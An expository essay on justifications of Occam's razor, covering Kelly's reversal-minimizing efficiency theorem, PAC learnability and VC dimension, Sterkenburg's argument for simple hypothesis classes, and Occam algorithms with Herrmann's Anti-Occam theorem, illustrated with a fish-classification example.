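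Suppose the conservation group asks how many species of fish use the strait. It knows that there are at most five and that the camera will eventually photograph each of them. Photographs of five species would establish the answer "five", which therefore has rank 0. With "five" set aside, photographs of four species would establish "four", which has rank 1. Continuing in this way gives "none" rank 5. By a theorem, a reliable method that needs at most n reversals exists if and only if every answer has rank n or less. The group can therefore reach the truth with at most five reversals, but a method that achieves this must always give either the simplest answer that fits the pictures so far or no answer.

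If the number of species is finite but has no known upper limit, every reliable method has an unbounded worst case, so worst cases can no longer be used to rank the methods. Kelly deals with this in *Ockham's razor, empirical complexity, and truth-finding efficiency* by sorting worlds by how many *empirical effects* they contain. An empirical effect is roughly something that can take arbitrarily long to appear but is unmistakable once it does. Here each new species is an effect, and worlds with fewer effects are simpler. Kelly then compares the methods' worst cases among worlds with three species, separately among worlds with four, and so on.

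The proof idea resembles the emerald argument. Suppose the group has photographed three species. One method keeps answering "three". Another switches from "three" to "four", expecting a rare species to turn up. If none does, it must eventually return to "three", having made two reversals while the first method made none. A fourth species can then appear, and later a fifth, each forcing both methods to change. However many species there are, the method that switched early makes at least two more reversals in the worst case.

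Kelly (2007) proves a general version in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*. Kelly judges a method by how many times it gives a false answer, how many times it reverses its answer, and how late the reversals come. A method minimizes these in the worst case if and only if it always chooses the simplest theory compatible with experience and keeps it for as long as it remains the simplest. Kelly likens the simple theory to a highway and other starting points to back roads, which lead to the same place but with more turns.

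Simplicity in this sense sometimes differs from ordinary parsimony. Schulte applied the analysis to particle physics, where conservation laws explain why certain reactions never occur. The method with the fewest reversals in the worst case adopts laws that rule out as many unobserved reactions as possible. On the available data, these laws make the same predictions as physicists' conservation laws for quantities such as electric charge. But a theory with more independent laws counts as simpler here because it excludes more reactions. The method must also sometimes postulate hidden particles to keep its laws. Someone who prefers fewer laws or fewer particles might object to these results.

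### Whether fewer reversals are a reason to believe

The theorem doesn't make the simplest theory more probable. If the group answers "three", the theorem gives no reason to think that a fourth species is absent, and it doesn't limit how many reversals may still come. In physics, the simpler theory has sometimes been wrong. *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth* (Kelly and Genin, 2014) mentions the discovery that some particle processes differ from their mirror images. Physicists had expected mirror symmetry so firmly that refuting it led to a Nobel Prize.

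A Bayesian might try to supply the missing probability, but Kelly objects that the simple theory's advantage would then come entirely from the prior. Suppose a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex theory in nine. Suppose also that each theory has a probability of 1/2, with the complex theory's share divided equally among its nine versions. If the data then rule out eight of those versions and fit the ninth as well as they fit the simple theory, the simple theory is nine times as probable as the complex one. Someone who instead gave all ten possibilities equal probability would find the remaining two equally probable. The data can't determine whether the theories or their versions should start with equal probability.

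Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, argues that if simplicity helps to select even the best-tested theories, and the only argument for it concerns efficiency, then we have been given no reason to rely on what those theories predict. An engineer who uses a theory of materials to design a bridge needs to know whether the bridge will stand, and being told that the theory was a good place to start is little help. John Norton similarly objects that the argument concerns only economy of search.

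Kelly's general view of justification provides a reply. On his university page, *Kevin T. Kelly*, he writes that a procedure is justified by the provable fact that "no other method could do better". If no method can guarantee the truth without a risk of reversals, it is unreasonable to demand one that does. This is a good defence of the policy, but it doesn't answer Fitzpatrick. The best available policy's current recommendation can still be too uncertain to build on, and Kelly himself denies that simplicity indicates the truth.

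Another objection concerns the worst case. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, one participant complains that the rules and an opponent who always does the most damage seem designed to make the razor win. Another replies that Kelly at least assumes no prior in favour of simplicity. Both have a point, as the emerald table shows. If the first two emeralds are green, anyone who thinks the third is more likely to be blue than green will *expect* fewer reversals from the method that predicts a switch at the third. The worst-case argument gives this person no reason to think otherwise.

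Even without probabilities, the choice of criterion matters. A method that waits for the first emerald before answering "all green" never makes more reversals than one that gives that answer from the start, and it makes fewer if the first emerald is blue. By the same reasoning, waiting for two emeralds is better still, and so on without end. Schulte proved that every reliable method can be improved in this way unless the evidence is sure to settle the question eventually. He therefore judges reversals by the worst case and compares methods case by case only for speed. This is a judgment about how to weigh competing aims, though a reasonable one, since a method that waited forever would never conclude that all emeralds are green.

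He leaves expected values aside because they would make a method's merits depend on someone's personal probabilities. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, objected that the approach in general neglected probability, the central concept in standard accounts of scientific inference, and was very far from scientific practice. Most statisticians are satisfied with a method that succeeds with probability one, and Suppes doubted that any interesting scientific example requires success in every possible world.

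### How much the argument constrains

The recommendation also depends on unexamined background assumptions. Suppose we learn that any switch must come by the thousandth emerald. Waiting for that emerald then guarantees the truth with no reversals, so an inquirer who aims to avoid reversals should give no answer until then. A faster method could answer "all green" or predict a switch earlier, but it might have to reverse either answer. Schulte acknowledges that speed and stability can conflict, and leaves the inquirer to balance them.

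Suppes remarked that examining background assumptions is often an important part of science, yet Kelly's logic of inquiry leaves it out. Kelly could reply, as Suppes suggested, that another scientist who doesn't share the assumptions can investigate them. But that investigation will have its own background assumptions, so it continues the regress that the local view of induction already faced.

Even where the assumptions are secure, the constraint on short-run belief is fairly weak. The theorem about reversals also permits giving no answer, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a complete prescription for the short run. We have to add the aim of speed to require an answer, as in the emerald example. When two equally simple theories fit the data, avoiding reversals requires waiting until further observations decide between them.

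Genin and Kelly have also studied a more modest aim, avoiding giving up a true answer for a false one. Few people would dispute that such reversals are bad. This aim still counts against the method that jumped from three species to four, since the method may return to "three" even though a fourth species will appear later. But it no longer favours "all green". A method can predict a switch at the third emerald, then at the fourth, then at the fifth, and give up each prediction only when a green emerald refutes it. As long as it eventually adopts "all green" and keeps it until a blue emerald appears, it never gives up a true answer. The case for "all green" therefore depends on treating moves from one false answer to another as bad.

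All these results assume that observations can conclusively refute an answer, which is rarely true in statistics. A million tails in a row don't strictly contradict the claim that a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Genin's statistical version therefore replaces reversals with drops in the chance of giving the right answer as the sample grows. For example, a method might have a 90 per cent chance of recognizing an effective vaccine in a trial of 1,000 patients but only an 80 per cent chance in a trial of 1,500. Commonly used methods can have such drops. Genin showed that in many situations a method can keep the drops below a chosen limit, and derived a version of the razor from that aim.

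### Truth or accurate prediction

Kelly developed his argument partly because he rejected the usual one from predictive accuracy, on which simpler theories often predict better because complicated ones tend to overfit. He accepts that they often do, but denies that we can infer from this which theory is true.

Suppose someone tells the conservation group that the true border between sea bass and other fish is a curve with fifty adjustable numbers. With only 200 pictures, the group might estimate these numbers so badly that a straight line would make fewer mistakes. It would then have a good reason to use the line while knowing that it is false. Estimating accurately also differs from finding the true theory in the case of the Akaike Information Criterion, a popular score that rewards a theory for fitting the data and subtracts a penalty for each adjustable number. The score is meant to help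 estimate the source of the data accurately. Kelly points out that it needn't converge to the true theory, even in the easy problem of deciding which of two averages are zero.

Kelly also argues that good predictions can fail once somebody acts on them. Perhaps sea bass pass the camera mostly at midday, so bright pictures usually show sea bass. A hypothesis that relies on brightness may then have a low true risk. If the group installs a lamp, all the pictures become bright and the hypothesis fails. Someone who knew *why* brightness and sea bass went together could have foreseen this, and Kelly wants the razor to help find theories that explain such connections. Finally, he objects that overfitting depends on noise in the data, whereas a link between simplicity and truth should also hold without noise.

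Sterkenburg accepts these points but replies that they concern the scope of statistical learning theory. Someone who accepts the theory's goal of low true risk can still ask whether simplicity serves that goal. A false line that makes few mistakes is good enough for a group that wants to count fish with an unchanged camera setup, but a biologist who wants to know what would happen if the river grew warmer needs more than a low error rate under present conditions.

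## From learnability to a preference for simple hypothesis classes

If the conservation group only wants to count fish with an unchanged camera, simplicity matters only if it helps lower true risk. It might, because the bound for empirical risk minimization (ERM) gets looser as the hypothesis class gets larger. But that bound applies only to finite classes, and the class of straight lines is infinite. Sterkenburg bases an argument for simplicity on a more general theorem, which identifies exactly which classes allow such a guarantee.

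### Learnability

The earlier bound describes an average over all the samples the group might draw. The general theory describes how often the result is good. The group chooses two small numbers. The first, ε, is how much worse than the best hypothesis in the class its own choice may be. The second, δ, is the probability of drawing a sample on which the choice is worse than that. A class H is *learnable* if there are a method A and a sample size m_H(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every source D and every m ≥ m_H(ε, δ),

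P_S∼Dᵐ [ L_D(A(S)) ≤ min_h∈H L_D(h) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The full name of this property is "probably approximately correct" learnability, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. The required sample size depends on the class, ε and δ, but not on D. The group can therefore work out how many pictures to label before it knows anything about the fish. It could not do this for nearest-neighbour learning, which can take arbitrarily long on some sources.

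### Uniform convergence

ERM goes by empirical error, so it works well if empirical error is close to true risk for every hypothesis it might choose. A class has *uniform convergence* if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size, again independent of D, from which on

P_S∼Dᵐ [ |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Because "for every h in H" is inside the brackets, a single sample has to represent all the hypotheses at once. If it were outside, the condition would concern one hypothesis at a time, and every class would satisfy it by the law of large numbers. In the river example, the class of all possible hypotheses fails the condition because no sample represents the whole class. Every sample has a hypothesis that memorizes it, with an empirical error of 0 and a true risk of about 0.3.

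Finite classes pass the test. For one fixed hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap larger than ε to 2 exp(−2mε²). The probability that at least one of |H| hypotheses has such a gap is at most the sum of these probabilities, 2|H| exp(−2mε²). Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives the *error term*

ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m) ).

For 1,000 lines and δ = 0.05, the error term is 0.163 with 200 pictures and 0.023 with 10,000.

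ERM's guarantee now takes one line to derive. Let ĥ be the hypothesis that ERM returns and h* the best one in the class. On any sample where all the gaps are at most ε,

L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ L_S(h*) + ε ≤ L_D(h*) + 2ε.

The first and third steps hold because the gaps between empirical error and true risk are small. The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical error in the class. The error term appears twice because the chosen line's empirical error may be below its true risk while the best line's is above. If the best of the 1,000 lines has a true risk of 0.25, ERM with 10,000 pictures finds a line with a risk of at most 0.296 on at least 95 per cent of samples.

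The first step is useful by itself because it shows that the chosen line's true risk is at most its empirical error plus 0.023, which the group can calculate. Sterkenburg calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee. It helps the group notice when its whole class of lines is poor. The comparison with h* doesn't help with this, because it holds even if h* is useless.

### VC dimension

For infinite classes, the sum over hypotheses is infinite, so the derivation fails. But many lines label the same 200 pictures identically, and on those pictures they count as one hypothesis. The relevant size of the class is therefore the number of different label patterns it can produce on the pictures.

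A class *shatters* a set of cases if it contains a hypothesis for every way of labelling them. The *VC dimension* of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

In the class of half-planes, a straight line divides the square, and either side may be "sea bass". The three points A (0.2, 0.2), B (0.8, 0.2) and C (0.5, 0.8), written as (size, brightness), can be labeled in eight ways. Four lines are enough to produce all eight labelings, because each line gives two, depending on which side counts as sea bass.

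| Line | Points it separates | Labels of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| brightness = 0.9 | none | 000 and 111 |
| size = 0.35 | A from B and C | 100 and 011 |
| size = 0.65 | B from A and C | 010 and 101 |
| brightness = 0.5 | C from A and B | 001 and 110 |

Half-planes therefore shatter these three points, and the class of half-planes has VC dimension at least 3. Half-planes can't shatter three points on a straight line, since no line separates the middle point from the other two, but the definition requires only one set of three points that can be shattered.

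For any four points, there is a labelling that no half-plane can produce. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no half-plane can label it 0 and the corners 1, because a half-plane that contains all three corners contains the whole triangle. Similarly, if three of the points lie in a row, no half-plane can label the middle one 0 and the outer two 1. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral. No half-plane can label one pair of opposite corners 1 and the other pair 0, because the diagonals cross, and the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the boundary line. So the VC dimension of half-planes is 3.

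Similar reasoning gives the VC dimension of other classes.

| Class | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| A single hypothesis | 0 |
| "Sea bass if the size is at least a", for any a | 1 |
| Half-planes | 3 |
| Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, sea bass inside | 4 |
| Regions with a quadratic border | 6 |
| Regions with a polynomial border of degree 10 or less | 66 |
| Regions with a polynomial border of any degree | infinite |

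A finite class H can't shatter more than log₂|H| points, because it needs a separate hypothesis for each labeling of the points. A class of a thousand hypotheses therefore has a VC dimension of at most 9. If the hypotheses are all half-planes, the VC dimension is at most 3, so counting hypotheses can greatly overstate what a class can fit.

A class with finite VC dimension d can produce only a small fraction of the possible labelings of a set much larger than d. Sauer's lemma states that such a class can label m points in at most (em/d)ᵈ ways once m is larger than d + 1, where e is about 2.718. This bound grows as a power of m, while the number of possible labelings, 2ᵐ, grows exponentially. A slightly sharper form of the lemma implies that half-planes can label 200 pictures in at most about 1.3 million ways, out of about 10⁶⁰.

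### The fundamental theorem

For binary classification, the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory* states that the following are equivalent:

- H has uniform convergence.
- H is learnable.
- ERM learns H.
- H has finite VC dimension.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis established the connection with uniform convergence in 1971, and Anselm Blumer and colleagues connected it to learnability in the 1980s.

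A learnable class must have finite VC dimension. This follows from the no-free-lunch argument with 2m points. With 400 points and 200 labeled pictures, every method has an expected risk of at least 1/4 under some labeling. If the class shatters the 400 points, one of its hypotheses fits this labeling perfectly and has a risk of 0, so the method's risk is all estimation error. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters some set of 2m points for every m, so no sample size can guarantee an expected estimation error below 1/4. The argument covers every method, not only ERM.

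The converse, that finite VC dimension ensures uniform convergence, is harder to prove. The proof uses an imagined second sample of the same size from the same source. If a hypothesis's empirical error on the first sample is far from its true risk, it will usually also be far from its error on the second. So it is enough to show that the class is unlikely to contain a hypothesis whose errors on the two samples differ greatly. This comparison involves only 2m pictures, on which even an infinite class produces a limited number of patterns.

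Each picture in one sample can be paired with a picture in the other. Because all the pictures come independently from one source, we can treat a coin toss as deciding which picture of each pair went into which sample. For any one pattern of labels, a very uneven division of the mistakes between the samples would require very lopsided tosses. With 10,000 pictures in each sample, the probability that a given pattern's error shares differ by more than 0.1 is below 4 in 10²². Half-planes can produce at most about 6 trillion patterns on the 20,000 pictures. Multiplying the two numbers shows that the probability of at least one half-plane having error shares that differ by more than 0.1 is at most about 2 in a billion.

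As m grows, the probability for each pattern shrinks exponentially while the number of patterns grows only like a power of m, so their product goes to zero whatever the source. If the VC dimension is infinite, the number of patterns can also grow exponentially, so the argument fails.

A more careful proof shows how much data a class needs. For a class with finite VC dimension d, there is a constant C such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis's empirical error is within

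C × √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / m )

of its true risk. The same C works for every class and every source. Halving the error term takes four times as many pictures. With δ = 0.05, polynomial borders of degree 10 need about 11.5 times as many pictures as half-planes for the same error term, because (66 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 11.5. Extra confidence is much cheaper. For the same polynomial borders, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 takes only 9 per cent more pictures.

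The amount of data needed also has a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant. So rich classes do need more data in the worst case, and the requirement isn't just the result of a loose proof.

### The core argument

The fundamental theorem is a characterization theorem like those of formal learning theory, since it identifies what someone must assume to be able to succeed in a given sense. Sterkenburg turns it into what he calls the core argument for Occam's razor. With its assumptions written out, the argument runs as follows:

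1. A class allows a learnability guarantee only if its VC dimension is finite, and a lower VC dimension allows a stronger guarantee.
2. A class with a lower VC dimension is simpler.
3. Learners should aim for such guarantees, and for stronger ones where they can.
4. The class should express what the learner already assumes about the problem.

Therefore, learners should express what they already assume in as simple a class as they can.

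Only the first premise is mathematical. The second is a claim about the meaning of "simple", which the next section examines. The third is a value judgement about what to aim for, and the fourth comes from the pragmatist view that inquiry starts from existing beliefs.

The upper and lower bounds on the required sample size have different constants, so the theorem doesn't strictly rank two classes with VC dimensions of, say, 3 and 4. But when one class contains another, the smaller class never needs a larger sample for uniform convergence. For example, a sample that represents every quadratic border also represents every straight one, because straight borders are special cases of quadratic ones.

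The argument does not assume that the domain is simple, as the methodological reading of the razor requires. None of its premises concerns the river, and the guarantee for half-planes holds even if the true border is extremely crooked. The argument constrains what the group assumes before seeing the data, and ERM can then choose any hypothesis in the class, whereas the usual advice is to pick the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

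Suppose the group believes that sea bass occupy a single patch of the square, without dents or holes. It could supply the class of all such convex regions. But this class shatters any number of points on a circle, since a polygon with any selection of them as its corners leaves out the rest. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite, so there is no guarantee. If the group allows only four-sided convex regions, the VC dimension is 9. If it also requires horizontal and vertical sides, the VC dimension is 4. All three classes are attempts to express the same informal belief, and the argument is a reason to choose the rectangles. But rectangles commit the group to more than it believed, and they will fit badly if the patch is a slanted oval.

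### The class with one member

The main objection is that this preference, taken to its extreme, seems to favor dogmatism. A class with a single hypothesis has VC dimension 0, and ERM finds the best hypothesis in it without any pictures, because there is only one. If the group adopts the class whose only member is "nothing is a sea bass", it has a perfect learnability guarantee, but its fish counter is worthless.

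To see what has gone wrong, we can split the true risk of the learned hypothesis ĥ into two parts:

L_D(ĥ) = min_h∈H L_D(h) + [ L_D(ĥ) − min_h∈H L_D(h) ].

The first part is the approximation error and the part in brackets is the estimation error. A class that is too rich for the data tends to produce a large estimation error, which is overfitting. A class without any good hypothesis has a large approximation error, which is underfitting.

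The next table uses invented approximation errors for the river. Its estimation errors are half the square-root term in the quantitative theorem, with δ = 0.05. The single hypothesis is the exception, with an estimation error of exactly 0.

| Class | Approximation error | Estimation error, 200 pictures | True risk, 200 pictures | Estimation error, 10,000 pictures | True risk, 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
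| "Nothing is a sea bass" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Half-planes | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Quadratic borders | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Degree 10 or less | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

With 200 pictures, half-planes do best, although much better hypotheses exist in the richer classes. With 10,000, the richest class does best. In both cases, the single hypothesis has the lowest estimation error but not the lowest true risk.

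The fundamental theorem concerns only estimation error and puts no limit on approximation error, which depends on the unknown source. Sterkenburg acknowledges this asymmetry and says the argument's weak point is the premise that learners should aim for the guarantees. How far they should do so depends on what else they need and know.

The objection shows that a strong guarantee can't be the only aim. The group wants low true risk, and low estimation error leads to that only if the class contains a good hypothesis. But the argument still supports a limited preference for simplicity. If the group has no reason to expect one class's best hypothesis to be better than another's, it should choose the class with the lower capacity.

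This situation may be rare. In a nested sequence such as half-planes, quadratic borders and so on, the richer class's best hypothesis is always at least as good as the simpler one's. Moving to the richer class helps only if the best hypothesis improves by more than the estimation error grows. In the table, moving from half-planes to degree 10 adds 0.20 to the estimation error with 200 pictures, but only about 0.03 with 10,000. The theory helps the group estimate this increase, but the group has to judge for itself how much the best hypothesis improves.

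### Whether prior knowledge is a sufficient check

Sterkenburg answers the objection by pointing to the learner's prior knowledge. Someone who can reasonably adopt a one-member class has nothing left to learn. The conservation group is labelling pictures because it doesn't know where the border is, so a class with only one border would misrepresent what it knows. Prior knowledge therefore limits how simple a class the learner can reasonably adopt.

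This is a good answer for a group that is honest about its ignorance, but it doesn't apply to a sincere dogmatist who is certain that no sea bass ever enter the strait. The one-member class does express what the dogmatist already assumes, so the norm allows it. De Canson raised the same difficulty for Bayesian learners, whose rule also carries an unjustified starting point forward.

The limit on true risk also makes a bad assumption easier to detect when the class is very simple, because empirical error then stays close to true risk. Suppose the dogmatist's hypothesis is instead "everything is a sea bass", and the volunteers find that it mislabels 140 of 200 pictures. The error term for a single hypothesis is 0.096, so if the sample is representative, the true risk is at least 0.60. A very rich class can fit the sample perfectly and still do badly on new pictures. Simplicity doesn't make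 the assumption itself any better, however.

If the group then uses the pictures that refuted the old class to design a new one, it needs new pictures for ERM, just as it would after looking at validation results.

Another way to avoid the extreme is to require only that the guarantee be good enough. Grote and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg quotes, say that the guarantees "tell us how rich a function space we can afford to search" with a given amount of data. On this reading, a group with 10,000 pictures that is content with an error term of 0.05 can use the richest class that meets this target. Sterkenburg replies that a simpler class would still have a stronger guarantee. That is true, but once the guarantee is good enough, reducing the approximation error may well matter more than strengthening the guarantee further. This reading seems closer to what the group should do, and it supports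 an upper limit on capacity rather than a preference for ever lower capacity.

Prior knowledge can also be too weak for the norm to be useful. If the group knows only that some reasonably smooth border exists, every class that expresses this may be too rich for a meaningful bound. Sterkenburg accepts that this would seriously restrict the argument if such cases were the rule. The norm had a clear role in older work. When Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced convolutional neural networks for reading handwritten digits in 1989, they deliberately kept the number of adjustable parameters low, and cited the reduced VC dimension as a reason to expect correct generalization. Since the rise of deep learning, engineers have generally preferred rich, generic classes that encode few specific assumptions.

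### Which simple class to choose

Domingos raises a different problem. The theoretical results "give no guidance as to how to select" a hypothesis class. He grants that if we pick a small class before looking at the data, and one of its members happens to fit the data well, we can expect that member to do well on new cases.

Many classes have the same VC dimension as half-planes. For example, we can cut the square into a million tiles and shuffle them, moving each half-plane's labels along with the tiles. The resulting regions look like confetti, but the class has the same VC dimension, and ERM has an equally strong guarantee. Nearly everyone would still choose the unshuffled half-planes, because they expect pictures with similar size and brightness to show similar things. This expectation comes from experience of fish and cameras, not from the theorem.

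Sterkenburg agrees with Domingos and sees the point as another expression of the fact that no absolute justification is possible. He thinks the core argument survives because it was meant only to support a simple way of expressing the learner's assumptions, which it takes as given, and not to find a good class.

The defence works because "good fortune" is an unfair description of how a biologist would choose a class, so the guarantee need not depend on luck. Still, reaching a low true risk may depend mostly on finding a class that contains a good hypothesis, and the norm doesn't help with that. It can also be hard to tell expressing an assumption from making a new one. When the group replaced convex regions with rectangles, it gained a guarantee by assuming more. Whether that was sensible depends on the shape of the patch, which the biologists have to judge.

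### Before and after the sample

Like the earlier bound on averages, the 95 per cent in these guarantees describes samples in general and doesn't automatically apply to the line the group finds on its actual sample.

In some cases it doesn't. Suppose the group chooses among 1,000 lines with 200 pictures, so that the error term is 0.163, and finds a line that mislabels only two of them, an empirical error of 0.01. But the group also knows from fieldwork that sea bass and mullet overlap so much in size and brightness that every hypothesis has a true risk of at least 0.2. The gap is therefore at least 0.19, so the bound is false for this line. The guarantee is still correct, because it allows for the bound to fail in 5 per cent of samples, and this sample must be one of them.

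Usually the group has no such extra knowledge. It can then use an argument in the style of Fisher or Neyman to move from the guarantee to a decision about its line. Testing the line on held-back pictures gives a tighter bound, but Sterkenburg points out that the same question of interpretation remains, because the test bound is also about samples in general.

For the same reason, the group has to choose its class without looking at the sample. Otherwise it could wait for its 200 pictures, write down the memorizing hypothesis, and declare a class containing only that hypothesis. The class would have VC dimension 0 and the hypothesis would have an empirical error of 0, so the group would appear to have perfect simplicity and perfect fit. Sterkenburg discusses a similar trick and explains that it misuses the guarantee. The hypothesis fits perfectly because the group built it from those pictures.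 If the group had fixed it beforehand, with its true risk of 0.3, the probability of no mistakes on 200 new pictures would have been about 1 in 10³¹.

### Loose bounds and changing sources

A guarantee that covers every source has to allow for the worst one. According to the bound for finite classes, the group needs about 8,500 pictures to be 95 per cent sure of getting within 0.05 of the best of 1,000 lines. Many real problems need far fewer. Sterkenburg cites experiments by David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro from 1992 that showed this.

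Loose bounds are a problem for the norm because it is based on comparing guarantees, and a class with a weaker guarantee can still have a lower estimation error on the source the group faces. The lower limit on sample size doesn't rule this out, since it implies only that each class has some difficult source, and the difficult sources for polynomial borders may look nothing like a river.

Assumptions about the source can also strengthen a guarantee without making the class simpler. For the class of size thresholds, which has VC dimension 1, the group would need about 1,600 pictures for an error term of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence if the constant in the general formula were 1. But if the group can assume that some threshold labels every picture correctly, 74 pictures are enough for ERM to find a threshold with a risk of at most 0.05 at the same confidence. The reduction comes entirely from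 assuming that the labels contain no noise and that the class contains a perfect hypothesis. A finite VC dimension is still necessary under this assumption, so the basic version of the core argument is unaffected. The assumption does matter for the graded version, on which simpler is always better, because choosing a simpler class is only one way to get a stronger guarantee.

Finally, a low VC dimension does not protect against a change in the source after training. Suppose that in November nine pictures in ten still come from the June source and one in ten comes from entirely new conditions. The true risk of any hypothesis can then change by at most 0.1, whether it is a straight line or a curve of degree 10. If all the pictures come from new conditions, there is no useful limit on the change for either.

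## Simple classes versus simple hypotheses

Sterkenburg's core argument is about hypothesis classes, but people usually take Occam's razor to favour the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well. A theorem from 1987 seems to support this usual reading.

### Learning by compressing the data

Anselm Blumer and three colleagues published the theorem in *Occam's razor* (1987). Roughly, it states that a method will predict new data well if it can always find a hypothesis that fits the old data and is close to the shortest that does. They concluded, in a passage Sterkenburg quotes, that the razor yields hypotheses that "with high probability will be predictive of future observations".

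We measure the length of a hypothesis by writing it as a string of bits, such as a computer program. If the conservation group has m labelled pictures, the labels take up m bits, one for each picture. A program much shorter than m bits that works out all the labels from the pictures has compressed the labels.

Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani give a precise definition in their 1994 textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. They assume that some target hypothesis c assigns all the labels without noise. An *Occam algorithm* is a method that, given any sample of m such cases, returns a hypothesis that

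- labels every case in the sample correctly, and
- is at most (n × size(c))^α × m^β bits long.

Here n is the number of bits that describe a case, size(c) is the length of the target's shortest description, and α and β are constants with α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1. Because β is below 1, the length limit grows more slowly than the number of labels. Storing the sample in a table takes n + 1 bits per case, so memorizing the sample doesn't satisfy the definition. The definition doesn't require the shortest hypothesis because, for many classes, finding it is computationally intractable.

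The proof is a counting argument, and it is simplest when the set H of permitted hypotheses is fixed. Call a hypothesis bad if its true risk is above ε. A bad hypothesis labels a random case correctly with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m cases with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The probability that at least one bad hypothesis fits them all is therefore at most |H| × (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than |H| × exp(−εm). This is no more than δ if

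m ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

With that many cases, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in H that fits the sample has a true risk of at most ε.

Suppose the group allows only programs of at most 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰¹ − 1 strings of that length or less, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 70. For a true risk of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.95, the bound is (70 + 3) / 0.05, or about 1,460 pictures. If the labels were noisy, the uniform convergence bound from the previous section would require about 14,700 pictures for an error term of 0.05.

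The argument still works if the length limit grows slowly enough with the sample. With a limit of 10√m bits, about 19,400 pictures are enough, and the limit at that point is about 1,390 bits. With a limit of half a bit per picture, no sample is large enough, because the number of permitted hypotheses grows faster than the data can eliminate bad ones.

Kearns and Vazirani apply the theorem to rules that require several conditions to hold at once. Suppose software records 1,000 yes-or-no features of each picture, and a picture shows a sea bass exactly when three particular features have the right values. For each feature, a rule can require it to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. There are therefore 3¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, and the bound is about 22,000 pictures.

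A greedy method can reduce this number. It lists every requirement that all the sea bass in the sample meet, then repeatedly picks the one that rules out the most remaining pictures of other things. Since three requirements would rule out all of these pictures, each step removes at least a third of those that remain. After 20 steps, none of about 3,100 pictures can be left. Far fewer rules have at most 20 requirements, so 3,100 pictures are enough for them.

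Kearns and Vazirani call the theorem "a formal justification of the Occam principle, albeit in a restricted setting". In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that if the razor is taken to recommend shorter hypotheses, a theorem of this kind "comes closer than one might have thought possible" to explaining mathematically why it works. He also sees an advantage over Bayesian versions of the razor, since the user only has to decide which hypotheses to consider, without giving each a prior probability.

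### Small sets of long hypotheses

The proof uses the length of the hypotheses only to count them. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the group instead picks 2¹⁰¹ − 1 hypotheses that each take a million bits to write down. The bound is still 1,460 pictures.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl had pointed this out in 1978, nine years before the theorem. He studied languages with a limit on how complex a sentence may be, and showed that a lower limit makes a well-fitting hypothesis more credible. But he added that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis", because any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. More precisely, he wrote, the results depend on how many patterns of labels the hypotheses produce on the sample, which is the idea behind VC dimension.

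The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives an extreme example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). A learner numbers all possible rules and, given a sample of m cases, considers only those whose serial number is p^(p^p) for some prime p no larger than m. With 130 cases there are 31 such primes. The probability that any of the 31 rules has a true risk above 0.05 and still fits all 130 cases is at most 31 × 0.95¹³⁰, or about 0.04. Yet the number of digits in the last rule's serial number is itself a 268-digit number.

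One reply is that these rules are simple after all, because "take the rule numbered p^(p^p), with p = 127" is a short description. On this view the rules have low *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The computer scientist Ming Li replied this way to a similar argument in *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*, a mailing-list discussion started by Leuenberger (2024). He wrote that if a method favours only a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity must be low, since there are not many of them.

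This works for Shalizi's primes, but Shalizi notes that a random set of rules would serve just as well. A short program can pick out a member of a random set only if it is given a list of the members, because it can then identify each one by its position. The members of any small class are simple in this sense, so calling them simple only means that the class is small.

### Herrmann's Anti-Occam theorem

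The philosopher Daniel Herrmann turned Pearl's observation into a theorem. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), he argues that if the theorem of Blumer and colleagues supported the razor, a very similar theorem would support favouring *more* complex hypotheses.

His theorem groups hypotheses by n, the number of bits that describe a case, and writes Hₙ for the hypotheses about cases of that length. It has three conditions:

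- Each Hₙ is finite, so some of its members are the most complex.
- The method considers only the C most complex members of Hₙ, where C is the number that the corresponding Occam algorithm would consider.
- Hₙ has a *similarity property*, which guarantees that at least one of those C hypotheses fits the sample.

Under these conditions, the Anti-Occam method needs the same number of examples as the Occam algorithm. Herrmann sees no conflict between the two theorems. He thinks learning succeeds in both cases because the method searches a restricted set that is sure to contain an approximately correct hypothesis. He thinks this success depends mostly on an unstated assumption, the similarity property, and that Occam algorithms need it too, because nobody knows in advance whether the target is one of the short hypotheses.

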